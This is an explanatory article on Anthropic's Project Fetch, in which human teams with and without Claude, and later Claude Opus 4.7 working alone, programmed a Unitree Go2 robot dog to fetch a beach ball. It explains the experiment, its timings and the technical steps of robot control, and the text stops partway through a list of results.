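# Project Fetch: Anthropic's 2026 rerun of its robot dog test, in which Claude outpaced human teams

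## What is Project Fetch, and what was claimed in June 2026?

Project Fetch is a pair of experiments in which the US company Anthropic tested whether its AI model, Claude, could help people program a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball, and later whether Claude could do the programming alone. In August 2025, two teams of Anthropic staff, one with Claude and one without, spent a day on the problem. In June 2026, Anthropic published a rerun with a newer version of the model, Claude Opus 4.7, and no human programmers. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports that Claude finished five programming tasks in an average of 12 minutes and 7 seconds over three trials. This was roughly 20 times faster than the quicker human team, which had needed 264 minutes for the same tasks. Claude could get the robot behind the ball but could not control the push well enough to bring the ball back.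 Neither human team had managed to bring it back in 2025 either.

The faster human team had help from an older model, Claude Opus 4.1, so the headline figure compares a newer Claude working alone with people assisted by an older one. The team without Claude finished only four of the five tasks, and took about twice as long on those four as the team with Claude.

Besides reporting a fast time, Ilie and colleagues write that Anthropic made no concerted effort to improve its models at robotics, and they credit the gain to general scaling, meaning the growth of models and their training across the board. They also describe a sequence they had already seen in cybersecurity, in which models first help people, then people help models, and finally models do most of the work themselves. From this they infer that "we are plausibly entering the early era of physical agentic AI", meaning AI that acts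 on the world through machines. But they say clearly that language models have not solved robotics. They measured the times on one type of robot and a handful of tasks, and "plausibly" seems about the right strength for their forecast of a new era.

### The model and the robot

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text, including computer code. Claude is a family of these models, and Opus 4.7 is one of them. The essay *Robot-Use Agents* describes agents like Claude as an outgrowth of language models that now handle other kinds of data too, which matters for a robot with a camera.

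A language model by itself only produces output. To open a file or send a command to a robot, it needs a harness, which is the software that gives it tools and files, runs the commands it writes and returns the results. The 2026 rerun used Claude Code, Anthropic's product for programming work. In such a harness, a model can work as a coding agent, which writes code, runs it, reads the output or error message, revises the code and tries again. This loop is well suited to Project Fetch because much of the project consists of getting a laptop to exchange data with an unfamiliar machine.

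When Anthropic writes that Claude worked without human assistance in the rerun, it means that nobody helped with the programming. A researcher still plugged the laptop into the robot, typed the opening prompt, and approved Claude's commands and each move to the next task.

Opus 4.7 is also no longer Anthropic's best model at this kind of task. *Project Pilot*, a later study by Anthropic and Andon Labs, tested how well AI models control a flying drone. Andon Labs, which builds tests for AI agents, compared 15 models, including Opus 4.7, and Claude Fable 5 did best.

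*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on a wider range of machines, identifies the robot as a Unitree Go2. Anthropic usually calls it a "robodog". It comes with a hand-held controller, a video camera and a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses and returns a cloud of 3D points. Anthropic did not build or modify a robot for the experiment, which was meant to test what someone without robotics training could do with a machine already on sale.

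### The eight tasks

The 2025 experiment was an uplift study. In such a study, researchers randomly divide participants into two groups, give one group access to an AI model, set both the same work, and measure the difference in performance, which is called the uplift. Anthropic had already used this method extensively in its research on AI and biological risk. *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that Anthropic recruited eight of its own researchers and engineers, none with extensive experience of robots, and randomly assigned them to two teams of four. Only Team Claude could use the model, while the members of Team Claude-less relied on the internet and one another.

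The rerun measures what Claude can do alone, using the human times from 2025 for comparison. Unlike the 2025 test, it does not compare people who have an AI model with people who don't, so it does not measure uplift.

Anthropic has used "phase" in two ways. In 2025 it used the word for the three levels of difficulty within the one-day experiment. In 2026 it called that whole experiment "Phase One" and the rerun, which tested a different model, "Phase Two". Below, "stage" means one of the three levels of difficulty, "the 2025 experiment" means the day in August with the human teams, and "the 2026 rerun" means the test of Opus 4.7 alone.

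Human steering decreases with each stage. In the first, the teams drove the robot with the manufacturer's controller to get a feel for the hardware, and Anthropic expected no uplift. In the second, they had to stop using the controller, connect their own computers and write their own software to drive the robot. In the third, the robot had to find and fetch the ball on its own.

| Stage | Task | In the 2026 rerun |
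|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bring the ball back with the manufacturer's controller | Left out |
| 2 | Connect a computer to the robot's video camera | Timed |
| 2 | Get usable data from the lidar | Timed |
| 2 | Write a program that lets a person steer the robot | Timed |
| 2 | Bring the ball back by steering with that program | Left out |
| 3 | Localization: plot where the robot is relative to where it has been | Timed |
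| 3 | Write a program that detects the beach ball | Timed |
| 3 | Autonomous fetch: the robot finds the ball and brings it back by itself | Attempted without success |

Anthropic left out two tasks. One required holding a controller, and Claude has no hands. In the other, a researcher drove the robot with Claude's program. Timing this would mostly have measured the researcher's driving, so Anthropic only checked that the program worked.

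Ilie and colleagues' main claim, made in their introduction, is that Claude was roughly 20 times faster than the quicker human team on "all tasks completed by our participants". Team Claude completed seven of the eight tasks in 2025, all except autonomous fetch, but the rerun timed only five of those seven. In the other two, a person watches the ball and steers the robot by hand, and Ilie and colleagues suggest that a human at the controls may still do better than the model at some tasks. The results therefore support a narrower claim, that Claude was about 20 times faster at the five programming tasks that at least one human team had finished.

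### Why Anthropic chose a game

Both experiments come from Anthropic's Frontier Red Team. In computer security, a red team attacks its own side's systems to find the weak points before an enemy does. Anthropic's team has a broader job. Its web page, *Frontier Red Team*, describes the work as stress-testing AI systems to learn the full extent of their present capabilities and to anticipate what comes next, and lists cybersecurity, national security and autonomous systems as areas of interest. A recruitment notice, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)*, gives the team's 2026 focus as self-improving and highly autonomous AI, especially in connection with "cyberphysical capabilities", roughly the ability to affect physical things through software.

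In 2025, the Frontier Red Team was interested in the more general skill involved in getting a robot to retrieve a beach ball. A model that can work out how to connect to an unfamiliar machine, read its sensors and drive it could in principle do the same with machines that matter more. Anthropic and Andon Labs later described the beach ball task itself as neither especially practical nor especially concerning. For the drone study, they deliberately picked a task with more obvious uses and abuses, finding and following a person.

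The game also followed from Project Vend, in which Anthropic had let Claude run a small shop in its office while people did the physical work. Replacing the people with a robot was a natural next step. Anthropic also already had a robot-dog test without a physical dog. Its system card for Claude 4 (May 2025), which reports the safety tests on those models, describes a task in which the model has to use reinforcement learning, a method that improves a program's behaviour through trial and reward, to train a four-legged robot to move. A score of 1 marked the threshold, which Anthropic derived from expert performance. Claude Opus 4 scored 1.25 in one run on an easier variant of the task, but generally stayed well below 1.

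Anthropic concluded from these simulated tests that Claude could not yet do such work fully autonomously. This made robotics a good subject for a trial that paired the model with people, since the trial needed a task where Claude might improve their performance but could not do everything itself. The experiment would also be worth repeating, because later models had a lot of room to improve.

The remaining reason was that Anthropic could not easily take its staff away from their jobs for more than a day. It needed a task hard enough to fill the day, but not so hard that both teams would make no progress and any uplift would go undetected. Fetching a ball, which had easier and harder versions, met both conditions. However, the result provides little direct evidence about useful work, and Anthropic concedes that the tasks were "academically interesting but practically trivial".

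The rerun also tested Anthropic's 2025 view that uplift often comes before autonomy, meaning that a model can frequently do alone later what it can help people do today. If that is right, an uplift study works as an early warning. Anthropic had a baseline for comparison because it had tried Opus 4.1 alone on the tasks before the human teams began, and the model got stuck at connecting to the robot. In the rerun, the expectation held on five tasks. This is only one case, however, and autonomous fetch has so far not followed the pattern.

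### Where the word "planning" came from

The headline of *Anthropic Makes 'Fetch' Happen As New Claude Models Beat Human Teams*, an article on the rerun by the financial news site Benzinga, continues with the words "on Robotics Planning Tasks". Ilie and colleagues do not describe the tasks as planning, and the word "planning" does not appear in the body of the article. The article is otherwise a fair summary. It reports the failed fetch and limits the claim about speed to the "subset of tested objectives", which is more careful than Anthropic's own introduction.

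In robotics, planning normally means working out a route or a sequence of movements before the robot carries it out. None of the five timed tasks mainly involves planning in this sense. Connecting to the camera and the lidar means finding the right software interface and getting data through it. The steering program passes a person's commands to the robot, localization tracks where the robot has been, and ball detection finds an object in an image. These are programming tasks, so "robot programming" would have been a better phrase for the headline.

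The tasks also did not require Claude to control the robot's legs. Berman and colleagues describe different levels at which a model can control a robot. At the lowest, the model sets the torque, or turning force, of each motor. At the highest, it gives steering instructions to a control policy, a rule or trained network that turns sensor readings and instructions into coordinated joint movements. Project Fetch stayed towards the upper end of this range. At one point in the 2025 experiment, Team Claude told its robot to move forward at one metre per second for five seconds, and nobody on the team had to work out what the robot's twelve joints should do. Ilie and colleagues say that none of the tasks involved the harder, low-level parts of robot control, such as developing a policy for the motors. This matters for interpreting the result because Berman and colleagues found that models mostly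 fail when they have to drive the joints themselves.

Berman and colleagues tested planning separately. They gave models high-level control of a simulated Go2 and an overhead map of a course, removed the camera, and required the full sequence of commands before the robot moved. The models improved with a few practice runs on a simple L-shaped hallway, but Opus 4.7 completed no trials on a longer course, even with twenty practice runs.

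## What does a programmer have to do to make a robot dog fetch a ball?

Every programming task in Project Fetch depends on the connection to the robot, and autonomous fetch needs the other parts to work together in one program. Anthropic has not published the code that Claude or the human teams wrote, so the steps below describe the task rather than Claude's solution.

### Connecting to the robot

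In this step, the programmer connects a laptop to the switched-on robot so that the laptop can receive sensor data and send commands. The Go2 can contain more than one computer. The University of Southampton's *ROS2 Control*, a guide for users of the university's Go2, lists an internal computer that Unitree keeps locked and an Nvidia Jetson, a small computer that users can log in to. Both computers use DDS (Data Distribution Service), a messaging system in which a program publishes messages under a named topic, such as lidar readings, and other programs on the network subscribe to the topics they need.

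People usually connect to the robot through Unitree's software development kit (SDK), ROS 2 or WebRTC. The SDK is a library of functions that C++ and Python programs can use to exchange DDS messages with the robot. ROS 2, the current generation of the Robot Operating System, is a large free collection of robotics software that can use the same messages. WebRTC is a technology for live video calls. Unitree's phone app uses it to connect to the robot, and so does a Python driver written by volunteers.

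The choice depends partly on the version of the robot. Unitree launched the Go2 in three versions, the Air, the Pro and the Edu, and the launch report *Unitree Launches Next-Generation Go2 Quadrupedal Robot Platforms, Starting at $1,600* mentions the Jetson only as an option on the Edu. Unitree supports its SDK only on the Edu, but a community package, *Unitree Go2 ROS2 SDK Project*, brings ROS 2 to all three versions.

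| Route | Link | Go2 versions | What the user needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree's SDK | Network cable | Edu | A fixed network address and the right SDK for the robot |
| ROS 2 | Network cable, or Wi-Fi with extra software or hardware | Edu; Air and Pro through the community package | ROS 2 and a matching version of the messaging software |
| WebRTC | Wi-Fi | Air, Pro and Edu | A driver that supports the robot's built-in software |

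Ilie and colleagues do not say which version they used. In the rerun, a researcher plugged the laptop into the robot, which is consistent with a wired connection but does not show whether Claude used the SDK or ROS 2.

Unlike a home router, the robot does not assign a network address to a laptop connected by cable, so the user has to set a fixed one. The University of Southampton recommends an address ending in 222 and has seen strange behaviour without it. The *Unitree Go2 User Manual* from MYBOTSHOP, the robot's German distributor, gives one ending in 51, and Unitree's setup instructions, reproduced in *unitree ros2*, give one ending in 99. All three belong to the same block of addresses, though a newcomer could easily read them as contradictory.

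The user then has to tell the messaging software which of the laptop's network connections leads to the robot. ROS 2 also needs matching software versions. Southampton's setup needs release 0.10.2 of CycloneDDS, which implements DDS. MYBOTSHOP's needs ROS 2 Foxy on Ubuntu 20.04, a combination from 2020 that few new laptops would have.

These errors are slow to find because they look alike. The University of Southampton's *Troubleshooting* page lists a wrong address, the wrong network connection and a mismatched version as possible causes when no topics appear. It helps to start with the most basic test, a ping, which is a short test message that shows whether the robot's computer responds. The user can then check whether topics appear, and then whether a topic carries any data. Over Wi-Fi, the wireless adapter can also become saturated and drop messages.

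Online advice can also lead a programmer to the wrong library. Unitree Robotics publishes two SDKs with similar names: unitree_legged_sdk for older robots such as the Go1 and A1, and unitree_sdk2 for the Go2. Instructions for a Go1 therefore look relevant to a Go2 owner.

Some advice is wrong about what the robot can do. The WebRTC driver works on the Go2 Air and Pro without any modification to the robot, according to *Unitree Go2 and G1 WebRTC Driver*, its page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. But when a Pro owner, pm-itit, asked on MYBOTSHOP's forum how to build a custom app with the phone app's functions, the distributor answered that this kind of autonomy needed the Edu (*Use custom app to do operations like with Unitree mobile app*). It was more careful with another owner, Shiv, saying that the Pro's video might be reachable but that it had not tried (*Pro Video transmission*).

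In 2025, Team Claude-less discarded the easiest way to connect to the robot after reading incorrect claims online. People who believe a false claim that something is impossible stop trying, so they never see the kind of error that usually prompts them to replace a wrong instruction.

pm-itit also tried the cable. One of the two computers in the instructions answered the ping and the other did not, and MYBOTSHOP suggested switching off every other network connection. But the silent address was the one that Southampton gives for the Jetson. Since that is an option on the Edu, the missing computer may never have been inside a Pro at all.

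The wireless route also has version problems. The driver's page lists support for Go2 firmware (the robot's built-in software) up to version 1.1.8. In *How to use WebRTC with firmware 1.1.11*, another Pro owner reports getting video and sound from the robot and making it wave and walk backwards, but not forwards. The owner was also using old example code, so the newer firmware may not be the cause.

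### Reading the camera and the lidar

Once the link works, the camera sends a stream of encoded video. The program decodes it into frames, each a grid of pixels with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. If the picture appears on the laptop, this step works.

The usual problem is delay. Video software often keeps frames in a queue, so a program that processes them more slowly than they arrive works on older and older images. If the robot is turning at 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) per second and the newest available image is 0.2 seconds old, the program's estimate of the ball's direction will be off by about 6 degrees. A common fix is to discard every frame except the latest.

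The lidar's basic output is a set of 3D points called a point cloud. MYBOTSHOP lists the Go2's standard lidar as having a 360 by 90 degree field of view and a minimum range of 5 centimetres. The data can reach the programmer in different forms. The WebRTC driver includes a decoder that turns the lidar's messages into a point cloud, while the ROS 2 topic in Southampton's guide carries a flat scan, which is a set of distances in one plane. In *Stop to Decide*, Suo, Yan and colleagues (2026) had a Go2 Edu follow a line, turn in a narrow corridor and climb a stepped platform, and took only the front, left and right distances from the lidar's software.

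A subscription can also fail silently. In ROS 2, the sender and receiver each have a setting for how strictly they guarantee delivery, and if the settings are incompatible, no data arrive. Southampton warns that the lidar topic needs a different setting from most. The community ROS 2 package now delivers seven lidar updates a second, up from about two. That is fine for mapping a room but slow for following a rolling ball.

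Raw points usually need filtering before they are useful, because some come from the floor and some may come from the robot's own body. *Autonomous Navigation of Quadrupeds Using Coverage Path Planning with Morphological Skeleton Map* (2025) describes a Go2 Edu whose software filters the point cloud at every update before using it to build a map.

Lidar can even find the ball if the ball is reflective enough. In *Toward Real-World Cooperative and Competitive Soccer with Quadrupedal Robot Teams* (2025), Unitree Go1 robots with an added lidar play with a highly reflective ball, and their software finds it by keeping only the brightest reflections. An ordinary beach ball may not reflect enough light for this, so a programmer using one will probably rely on the camera.

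### Writing the control program

The control program converts a person's input, such as a key press, into forward, sideways and turning speeds. In ROS 2, it publishes these speeds in a message on the topic for velocity commands. The robot's built-in walking controller turns them into steps.

A simple version is a loop that runs ten or twenty times a second. On each pass it checks which keys are down, sets the forward speed to perhaps 0.3 metres per second if the "up" key is pressed and to zero if not, and sends the message. ROS 2 already has a keyboard program that does this, and MYBOTSHOP's manual gives a single command to start it. The difficulty of this task therefore depends a good deal on how the programmer connected to the robot.

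The built-in controller saves a lot of work. In *Kine2Go*, Pałucki, Ciebiera and colleagues (2026) produced a collection of Go2 movements and the motor commands behind them. They explain that a program that drives the joints has to work out each command from the body's orientation and speed, the position of the joints and its own recent commands. They trained a separate control policy for each of 40 movements, with about two billion simulation steps per policy. Motor-level control also bypasses the safeguards that keep the robot balanced, and MYBOTSHOP warns that a robot in this mode can fall over or damage its joints.

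With velocity commands, the more likely danger is a collision. Southampton's guide warns that the robot moves as soon as a command arrives and has no built-in collision avoidance when driven this way. The robot may also fail to stop at once if the connection lags, a risk that MYBOTSHOP mentions for its own handheld console. That console has a dead man's switch, a button that the operator must hold down while driving. A home-made program should similarly send zero speeds when the operator releases the keys, and stop the robot if messages stop arriving.

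It also makes sense to limit which commands the program can send. *OpenGo* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) does this for a Go2 that receives instructions through a language model. The model can only choose from a library of tested skills and set values such as speed or turning angle within fixed ranges. Such limits are useful because an interface can include commands that shouldn't be run. Southampton's, for example, offers a front flip that its guide tells users not to use.

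### Keeping track of position

The basic method of localization is odometry, which means adding up many small movements into a path from the starting point. The program stores the robot's position as *x* and *y* and its heading as an angle *θ*. After each short interval Δt, it updates all three:

- new *x* = *x* + (forward speed × cos *θ* − sideways speed × sin *θ*) × Δt
- new *y* = *y* + (forward speed × sin *θ* + sideways speed × cos *θ*) × Δt
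- new *θ* = *θ* + turning speed × Δt

If the robot faces 30 degrees to the left of its starting direction and walks forward at 0.5 metres per second for a tenth of a second, *x* grows by 4.3 centimetres and *y* by 2.5.

The speeds should be measured, because a program that adds up the commanded speeds will get the position wrong whenever a foot slips or the robot takes a moment to start moving. On Southampton's setup, a ROS 2 topic supplies the robot's orientation and its position relative to where it was when the software started. The programmer only has to subscribe to the topic, convert the orientation from a quaternion (a set of four numbers) into a heading, and draw the plot.

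Errors build up because the robot calculates each new position from its last estimate. Roboticists call this drift, and errors in heading do the most harm. If a robot's heading estimate is off by 5 degrees, it will be about 35 centimetres off to the side after walking 4 metres, nearly the width of a 40-centimetre beach ball.

Lidar can reduce drift. Software compares each new point cloud with earlier ones and looks for the movement that best lines them up. If a wall ahead appears 10 centimetres closer, the robot has probably moved 10 centimetres towards it. Unitree has adapted a program of this kind, Point-LIO, for the Go2's lidar. The program combines the point cloud with readings from the inertial measurement unit, which measures rotation and acceleration. A game of fetch may not need a full map, and MYBOTSHOP's software also has a mode that navigates by odometry alone.

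The other common errors involve conventions for coordinates and angles. In ROS, *x* normally points forward, *y* points left and a positive turn goes left, whereas in an image *x* grows to the right and *y* grows downwards. A program that mixes these up can draw a path with the right shape but mirrored or rotated, and Team Claude lost time to a plot with flipped coordinates. Headings jump from 180 to −180 degrees, so a robot that goes from 179 to −179 degrees has turned 2 degrees, but simple subtraction gives a difference of 358.

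A programmer can catch many of these mistakes by driving the robot along a lopsided path. If the robot walks forward 2 metres, turns left and walks 1 more metre, the plot should show the same path. A square is a poorer test because it looks much the same when flipped.

### Finding the ball and measuring its distance

Ball detection locates the ball in a camera frame, usually with a bounding box, the smallest upright rectangle that contains the ball. The simplest method is a colour threshold. The program converts each pixel to hue, saturation and brightness, keeps the pixels whose hue lies in a chosen range, and takes the largest connected patch as the ball. This runs fast and needs only a few lines of code, but it can fail when the light changes or something else in the room has a similar colour.

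A trained object detector is a neural network that has learned from many labelled pictures what certain objects look like. Some influential early detectors proposed regions of the image that might contain something and then classified each region, which was slow. YOLO, short for "You Only Look Once", appeared in 2015 and predicts the boxes around all the objects in a single pass. Developers have released many versions since. *Learning Agile Striker Skills for Humanoid Soccer Robots from Noisy Sensory Input* (2025) uses YOLOv8, released in 2023, to find the ball for a humanoid robot. Ready-made versions often include a "sports ball" category, so a programmer may not have to train anything. Some newer detectors can find an object from a written description, such as "striped beach ball".

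There are so many detector versions that it is easy to pick an old one. Opus 4.7 did so in the rerun but still reached a working solution, and an old detector may be good enough for one large ball in a room. A trained detector can still have some of the weaknesses of colour thresholds. Team Claude trained its detector specifically on green balls, and it had trouble at first when the ball lay on green artificial grass. Detectors also miss the ball in some frames and report one where there is none, so it is sensible to have the program wait for several similar detections in a row before the robot acts.

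A bounding box gives the ball's direction, but a single camera like the one on the front of the Go2 doesn't measure distance. The programmer can calculate it from the ball's real size. An object twice as far away looks half as wide, and the exact relation depends on the camera's focal length, which programmers express in pixels and find by photographing a pattern of known size:

distance = focal length × real width ÷ width in the image

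A beach ball 0.4 metres across that appears 60 pixels wide to a camera with a focal length of 600 pixels is 600 × 0.4 ÷ 60 = 4 metres away. If the middle of the ball is 100 pixels to the right of the image's centre, the ball is about 9.5 degrees to the right, which is the angle whose tangent is 100 ÷ 600. At 4 metres, the ball is about 0.67 metres to the side.

Small errors in the box's width matter more at long range. If the detector draws the box 54 pixels wide instead of 60, the calculated distance rises from 4 metres to 4.4. At 1 metre the ball is 240 pixels wide, and a 6-pixel error changes the result by less than 3 centimetres. The estimate gets better as the robot approaches, until the ball no longer fits in the picture. At half a metre the ball would be 480 pixels wide. If the edge of the frame cuts off half of it, the program measures 240 pixels and puts the ball at 1 metre, twice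 its true distance.

Another method estimates the distance to the ball from the angle at which the camera looks down to the point where the ball meets the floor. It doesn't require the ball's size, but it depends heavily on the robot holding still. *Playful DoggyBot* (2024) gives the height of a standing Go2's body as about 30 centimetres. From a camera at that height, a point on the floor 4 metres away is 4.3 degrees below the horizontal. If the body tips by one degree and the program doesn't correct for it, the estimate is 3.2 or 5.2 metres, depending on the direction of the tilt.

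A walking robot tips and rolls all the time. *Playful DoggyBot* describes estimating a target's position as difficult while the robot is moving, even with a depth camera on the Go2's back. A depth camera measures a distance for each pixel. The humanoid in *Learning Agile Striker Skills for Humanoid Soccer Robots from Noisy Sensory Input* also has one. Its software reads the distance at the middle of the bounding box, calculates a point in space, and uses the head's joint angles to express that point relative to the body.

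The Go2 programmer has to make a similar conversion. The camera gives the ball's position relative to the camera, and the program has to convert that to a position relative to the robot. The program then uses the robot's position and heading from localization to place the ball on the same plot as the starting point. An error in any of these values carries over into the ball's calculated position.

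### Combining the parts into a fetch program

Programmers often combine the parts with a state machine, a program that is always in one of several named states, each with its own behaviour and rules for when to leave it. Suo and colleagues' robot used one with seven states, including line following, obstacle avoidance and a manoeuvre for narrow corridors. Only one part of the program could drive the robot at a time, which prevented conflicting commands. The robot completed the full course in 18 of 20 trials. A fetch program could use four main states: search, approach, line up and push.

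In the search state, the robot turns on the spot until the detector finds the ball in several consecutive frames. Turning in short steps with pauses takes longer but gives sharper images.

During the approach, the program sets the turning speed in proportion to the ball's angle. If the ball is 9.5 degrees (0.17 radians) to the right, the program might turn the robot right at 0.17 radians per second while the robot walks forward. The program also reduces the forward speed as the calculated distance falls, and stops the robot about a metre from the ball. If the ball disappears from view for more than a second or so, the program goes back to searching.

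The robot has to line up because it usually reaches the wrong side of the ball. If it walked straight from the home patch to the ball and kept going, it would push the ball further away. It has to get to the far side, so that the ball is between it and the patch.

The Go2 can walk sideways, which helps it get around the ball. If it sidesteps right at 0.3 metres per second while turning left at 0.3 radians per second, it moves in a circle with a radius of 1 metre and keeps facing the ball. Half the circle takes about ten and a half seconds. The program stops the circling when the ball and the home patch are in the same direction. The camera may be too far from the patch by then to show it clearly, so the program relies on localization for the direction home, which includes any drift that has built up.

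In the push state, the robot walks forward into the ball. The program has to keep tracking the ball and correcting the robot's course, because a light ball easily rolls off to one side. If it rolls too far, the robot has to line up again. The program ends when the ball is back on the patch.

How often the program can check matters in every state. On the stepped platform, Suo and colleagues' robot sometimes walked too far because its program detected the top too late. The complete program ran its stair check about 15 times a second, so at 0.3 metres per second the robot moved 2 centimetres between checks. In a test at about 30, 20 and 15 checks a second, the robot went too far in 22 of 45 trials when it kept climbing, but in only 1 of 45 when it paused to settle before each decision. A fetch program can also pause before each decision while the robot approaches the ball and lines up. Pausing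 helps less during the push, because the ball may keep rolling.

Researchers who want better ball control often train the robot instead. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Legged Ball Manipulation on Rugged Terrains with Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, trained two skills for dribbling, two for walking, and a network that switches between them. The network can run about ten times a second, while the skills set the positions of the robot's twelve joints 50 times a second. Because the skills control the joints, the robot can use its front legs to control the ball, which a program that sends only walking and turning speeds cannot make it do.

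## How did the human teams do in August 2025?

The team with Claude did better overall, finishing seven of the eight tasks while the team without Claude finished six. On the four programming tasks that both teams completed, Team Claude took 181 minutes and Team Claude-less took 361. The difference came from getting data out of the robot. Once Team Claude-less had a working video feed, it was faster than Team Claude at writing a control program and at localization.

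The experiment took place in a warehouse on a single day. Two randomly assigned teams of four each had their own robot, and a patch of fake grass served as home base. The organizers timed the tasks with stopwatches.

| Stage | Task | Team Claude | Team Claude-less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bring the ball back with the manufacturer's controller | About 7 minutes | About 10 minutes |
| 2 | Connect to the video camera | Faster | Slower, even with a hint |
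| 2 | Get usable data from the lidar | Faster | Slower, finishing near the end of the day |
| 2 | Write a control program | Slower | Faster |
| 2 | Bring the ball back with that program | Finished | Finished |
| 3 | Localization | Slower | Faster |
| 3 | Detect the ball | 83 minutes | Did not finish |
| 3 | Autonomous fetch | Did not finish | Did not finish |

Ilie and colleagues give Team Claude's total as 264 minutes for all five timed tasks and 181 for the four that both teams finished, which leaves 83 minutes for ball detection. The times for the first task are less certain. They come from *Can AI Program a Robot Dog?*, a machine-written summary of Anthropic's video about the experiment. The summary gives Claude the three-minute lead, which seems unlikely because the teams only had to drive the robot with a ready-made controller, and Anthropic did not expect Claude to provide an advantage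 at this stage.

Team Claude finished the four shared programming tasks 180 minutes sooner even though it was slower at two of them, so its combined lead on the other two, the camera and the lidar, must have been more than three hours. Some of that time may be counted twice, since Team Claude-less worked on the lidar and other tasks at the same time. Even so, Claude clearly helped most with connecting to the sensors.

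### Connecting to the robot

Claude helped its team try different ways of connecting to the Go2 more efficiently, and the team was not misled by some of the incorrect claims online. According to *Can AI Program a Robot Dog?*, Claude found suitable software libraries, suggested commands to install them, and wrote a "dog server", a script that let several laptops connect to the robot and share its camera feed. The four team members could then work on different problems while all seeing what their one robot saw. The team had a working controller and a view from the robot after about two and a quarter hours.

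Team Claude-less tried several approaches without success, running into mismatched packages and failed installations. It also gave up too early on the easiest way to connect because it believed a false claim it had read online. It still had no connection by the lunch break. After watching the team struggle for quite some time, the organizers took pity and gave it a hint.

Without the hint, Team Claude-less would probably have needed longer to connect, and might not have connected at all that day. Every later programming task depended on the connection, so the team could have ended the day with only the first task done. The experiment therefore probably understates how much Claude helped these particular people connect.

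The lidar was also much harder for Team Claude-less. The team left one member working on it while the others went on to stage three with only the camera. That member succeeded only near the end of the day, so for much of the time the team had three people for everything else.

Claude Opus 4.1, the model that Team Claude used, had also got stuck at connecting when Anthropic tried it alone before the experiment. Ilie and colleagues do not say how long they let it try or what tools it had, so this is weaker evidence than the timed results. But it makes Team Claude's success more interesting, because people working with the model connected long before the team without it, which was stuck until someone gave it a hint.

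One possible explanation is that Claude and the people made up for each other's weaknesses. Claude could quickly search through software libraries and write the code to try them, while the people could look at the robot, check the cable and judge when an approach wasn't working. Anthropic did not test this explanation, and confirming it would require a closer look at the team's conversations with Claude.

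Anthropic concludes in its 2025 report that people and AI models trying to affect the physical world through code currently find it surprisingly difficult to connect to hardware and understand it. The evidence is fairly convincing for this robot, but other machines may be different. The Go2 has several interfaces, and there is a lot of unreliable advice about them online, so a model that can sort through both has an unusually good chance to help. Claude might save users much less time on a robot with one interface and accurate instructions.

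### Where Team Claude-less was faster

Team Claude-less finished its control program sooner, but the program was harder to use. It showed the operator only occasional still images, so the operator had to steer partly from memory between them. Team Claude's program took longer to write but streamed video from the robot's point of view. The recorded times measured how long each team took to get a working program, and a better program earned no extra credit.

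The video would surely be worth the extra time to someone who planned to drive the robot every day. The simpler program was good enough for one fetch in a one-day test, since both teams brought the ball back.

In localization, Team Claude lost time mainly through a poor decision. Its members were trying several approaches in parallel, and one of them had almost solved the problem in about the time Team Claude-less needed to finish. The only error was that the plot's coordinates were flipped, which is usually easy to fix. But the team switched to another member's completely different approach, which did not work, and then went back and fixed the original program.

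Claude could have contributed to this. When writing a program takes hours, people have a strong reason to repair the one they already have. If an assistant can write another in a few minutes, starting again seems easy, even when the existing program needs only one small correction to work. But the same could happen in a team without AI, and one episode is not enough to show that Claude was the cause.

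Team Claude wrote 10,309 lines of code, about nine times as many as Team Claude-less, which wrote 1,136. Team Claude finished one more task, made progress on another and had a better controller, but this hardly accounts for the difference. Anthropic's 2025 report describes some of Team Claude's code as arguably a distraction from the task.

One such side project was a controller that took instructions in ordinary language. The team's main control program used laptop keys, but one member got a second version working that let people tell the robot to walk forward, walk backward or do push-ups. This was impressive for a day's work by people new to robots, but it did not improve the team's score. Anthropic says such exploration may be good outside a competition because it often leads to new ideas.

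Team Claude ran out of time on the final task, and its side projects may have slowed it down. It is hard to say how much, because the members often worked separately, and one person's experiment did not necessarily delay the other three. Team Claude-less also got distracted, enjoying the robot's built-in acrobatics after finally connecting to it. Over the day the robots danced, stood on their hind legs and did backflips, which startled many people in the room.

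### Mistakes in the instructions

While Team Claude-less was still trying to connect, Team Claude was already driving its robot with a program that Claude had largely written. Team Claude told the robot to walk forward at one metre per second for five seconds, but the other team's table was less than five metres away. The robot headed straight for the table, and an organizer grabbed it and switched it off before it hit anything.

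Anthropic fairly describes this as a human arithmetic error, but the type of command was also risky. It fixed the speed and duration in advance, so the robot would keep walking for the full five seconds whatever was in front of it. The robot could have stopped well short of the table if the operator had needed to hold down a key, or if each command had been limited to one second. Having Claude write most of the program did not ensure that it had such a safeguard, and people with little experience of robots may not think to ask for one.

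Another mistake involved ball detection. The organizers had arbitrarily assigned Team Claude the colour green for its robot's decorations and its ball. The team trained a detector to recognize green balls specifically, and it worked well in testing. But it failed at first when the ball was on the fake grass, which was also green.

This was a serious weakness because the grass was the robot's home base, and a robot that loses sight of the ball there may not be able to tell when it has finished. The tests had been easier than the real task because they left out the one background that closely matched the ball. Anthropic attributes the problem to the people, who had described the target too narrowly. A detector for beach balls of any colour would have had to use features other than colour, such as shape, and might have done better on the grass. Anthropic adds that an AI in the same position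 would also have to choose how specific to make its objective.

The team got past this problem and finished ball detection. By the end of the day, its robot could find the ball, walk up to it and move it around without human steering, but it could not control the ball well enough to bring it back. *Can AI Program a Robot Dog?* estimates that the team was perhaps an hour and a half from a complete solution. That was probably optimistic, since Opus 4.7 later did the earlier tasks in minutes but also failed at fine control of the ball.

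Team Claude-less did not get as far. It finished localization and made some progress towards detecting the ball, but never had a working detector to build into a fetch program.

### Mood and teamwork

Team Claude seemed a lot happier than the other team to the people watching. It had a working robot for most of the day, while the other team spent the morning without one and was nearly run over by Team Claude's robot. Towards the end, Team Claude grew frustrated too, as its members realized they would not finish stage three.

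Anthropic checked these impressions against audio recordings of both teams, which it had made for the video. Claude wrote a program for the analysis, using a method similar to standard ones in psychology. The program had lists of words that indicate positive emotion, negative emotion or confusion, and calculated what share of each team's words came from each list. It also estimated how often the teams asked questions. Anthropic's 2025 report gives four main results:

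- Team Claude-less spoke more negatively than Team Claude throughout the experiment.
- The difference in net emotion, meaning positive words minus negative words, was not statistically significant. Team Claude's disappointment at the end and Team Claude-less's excitement at getting things to work narrowed the gap.
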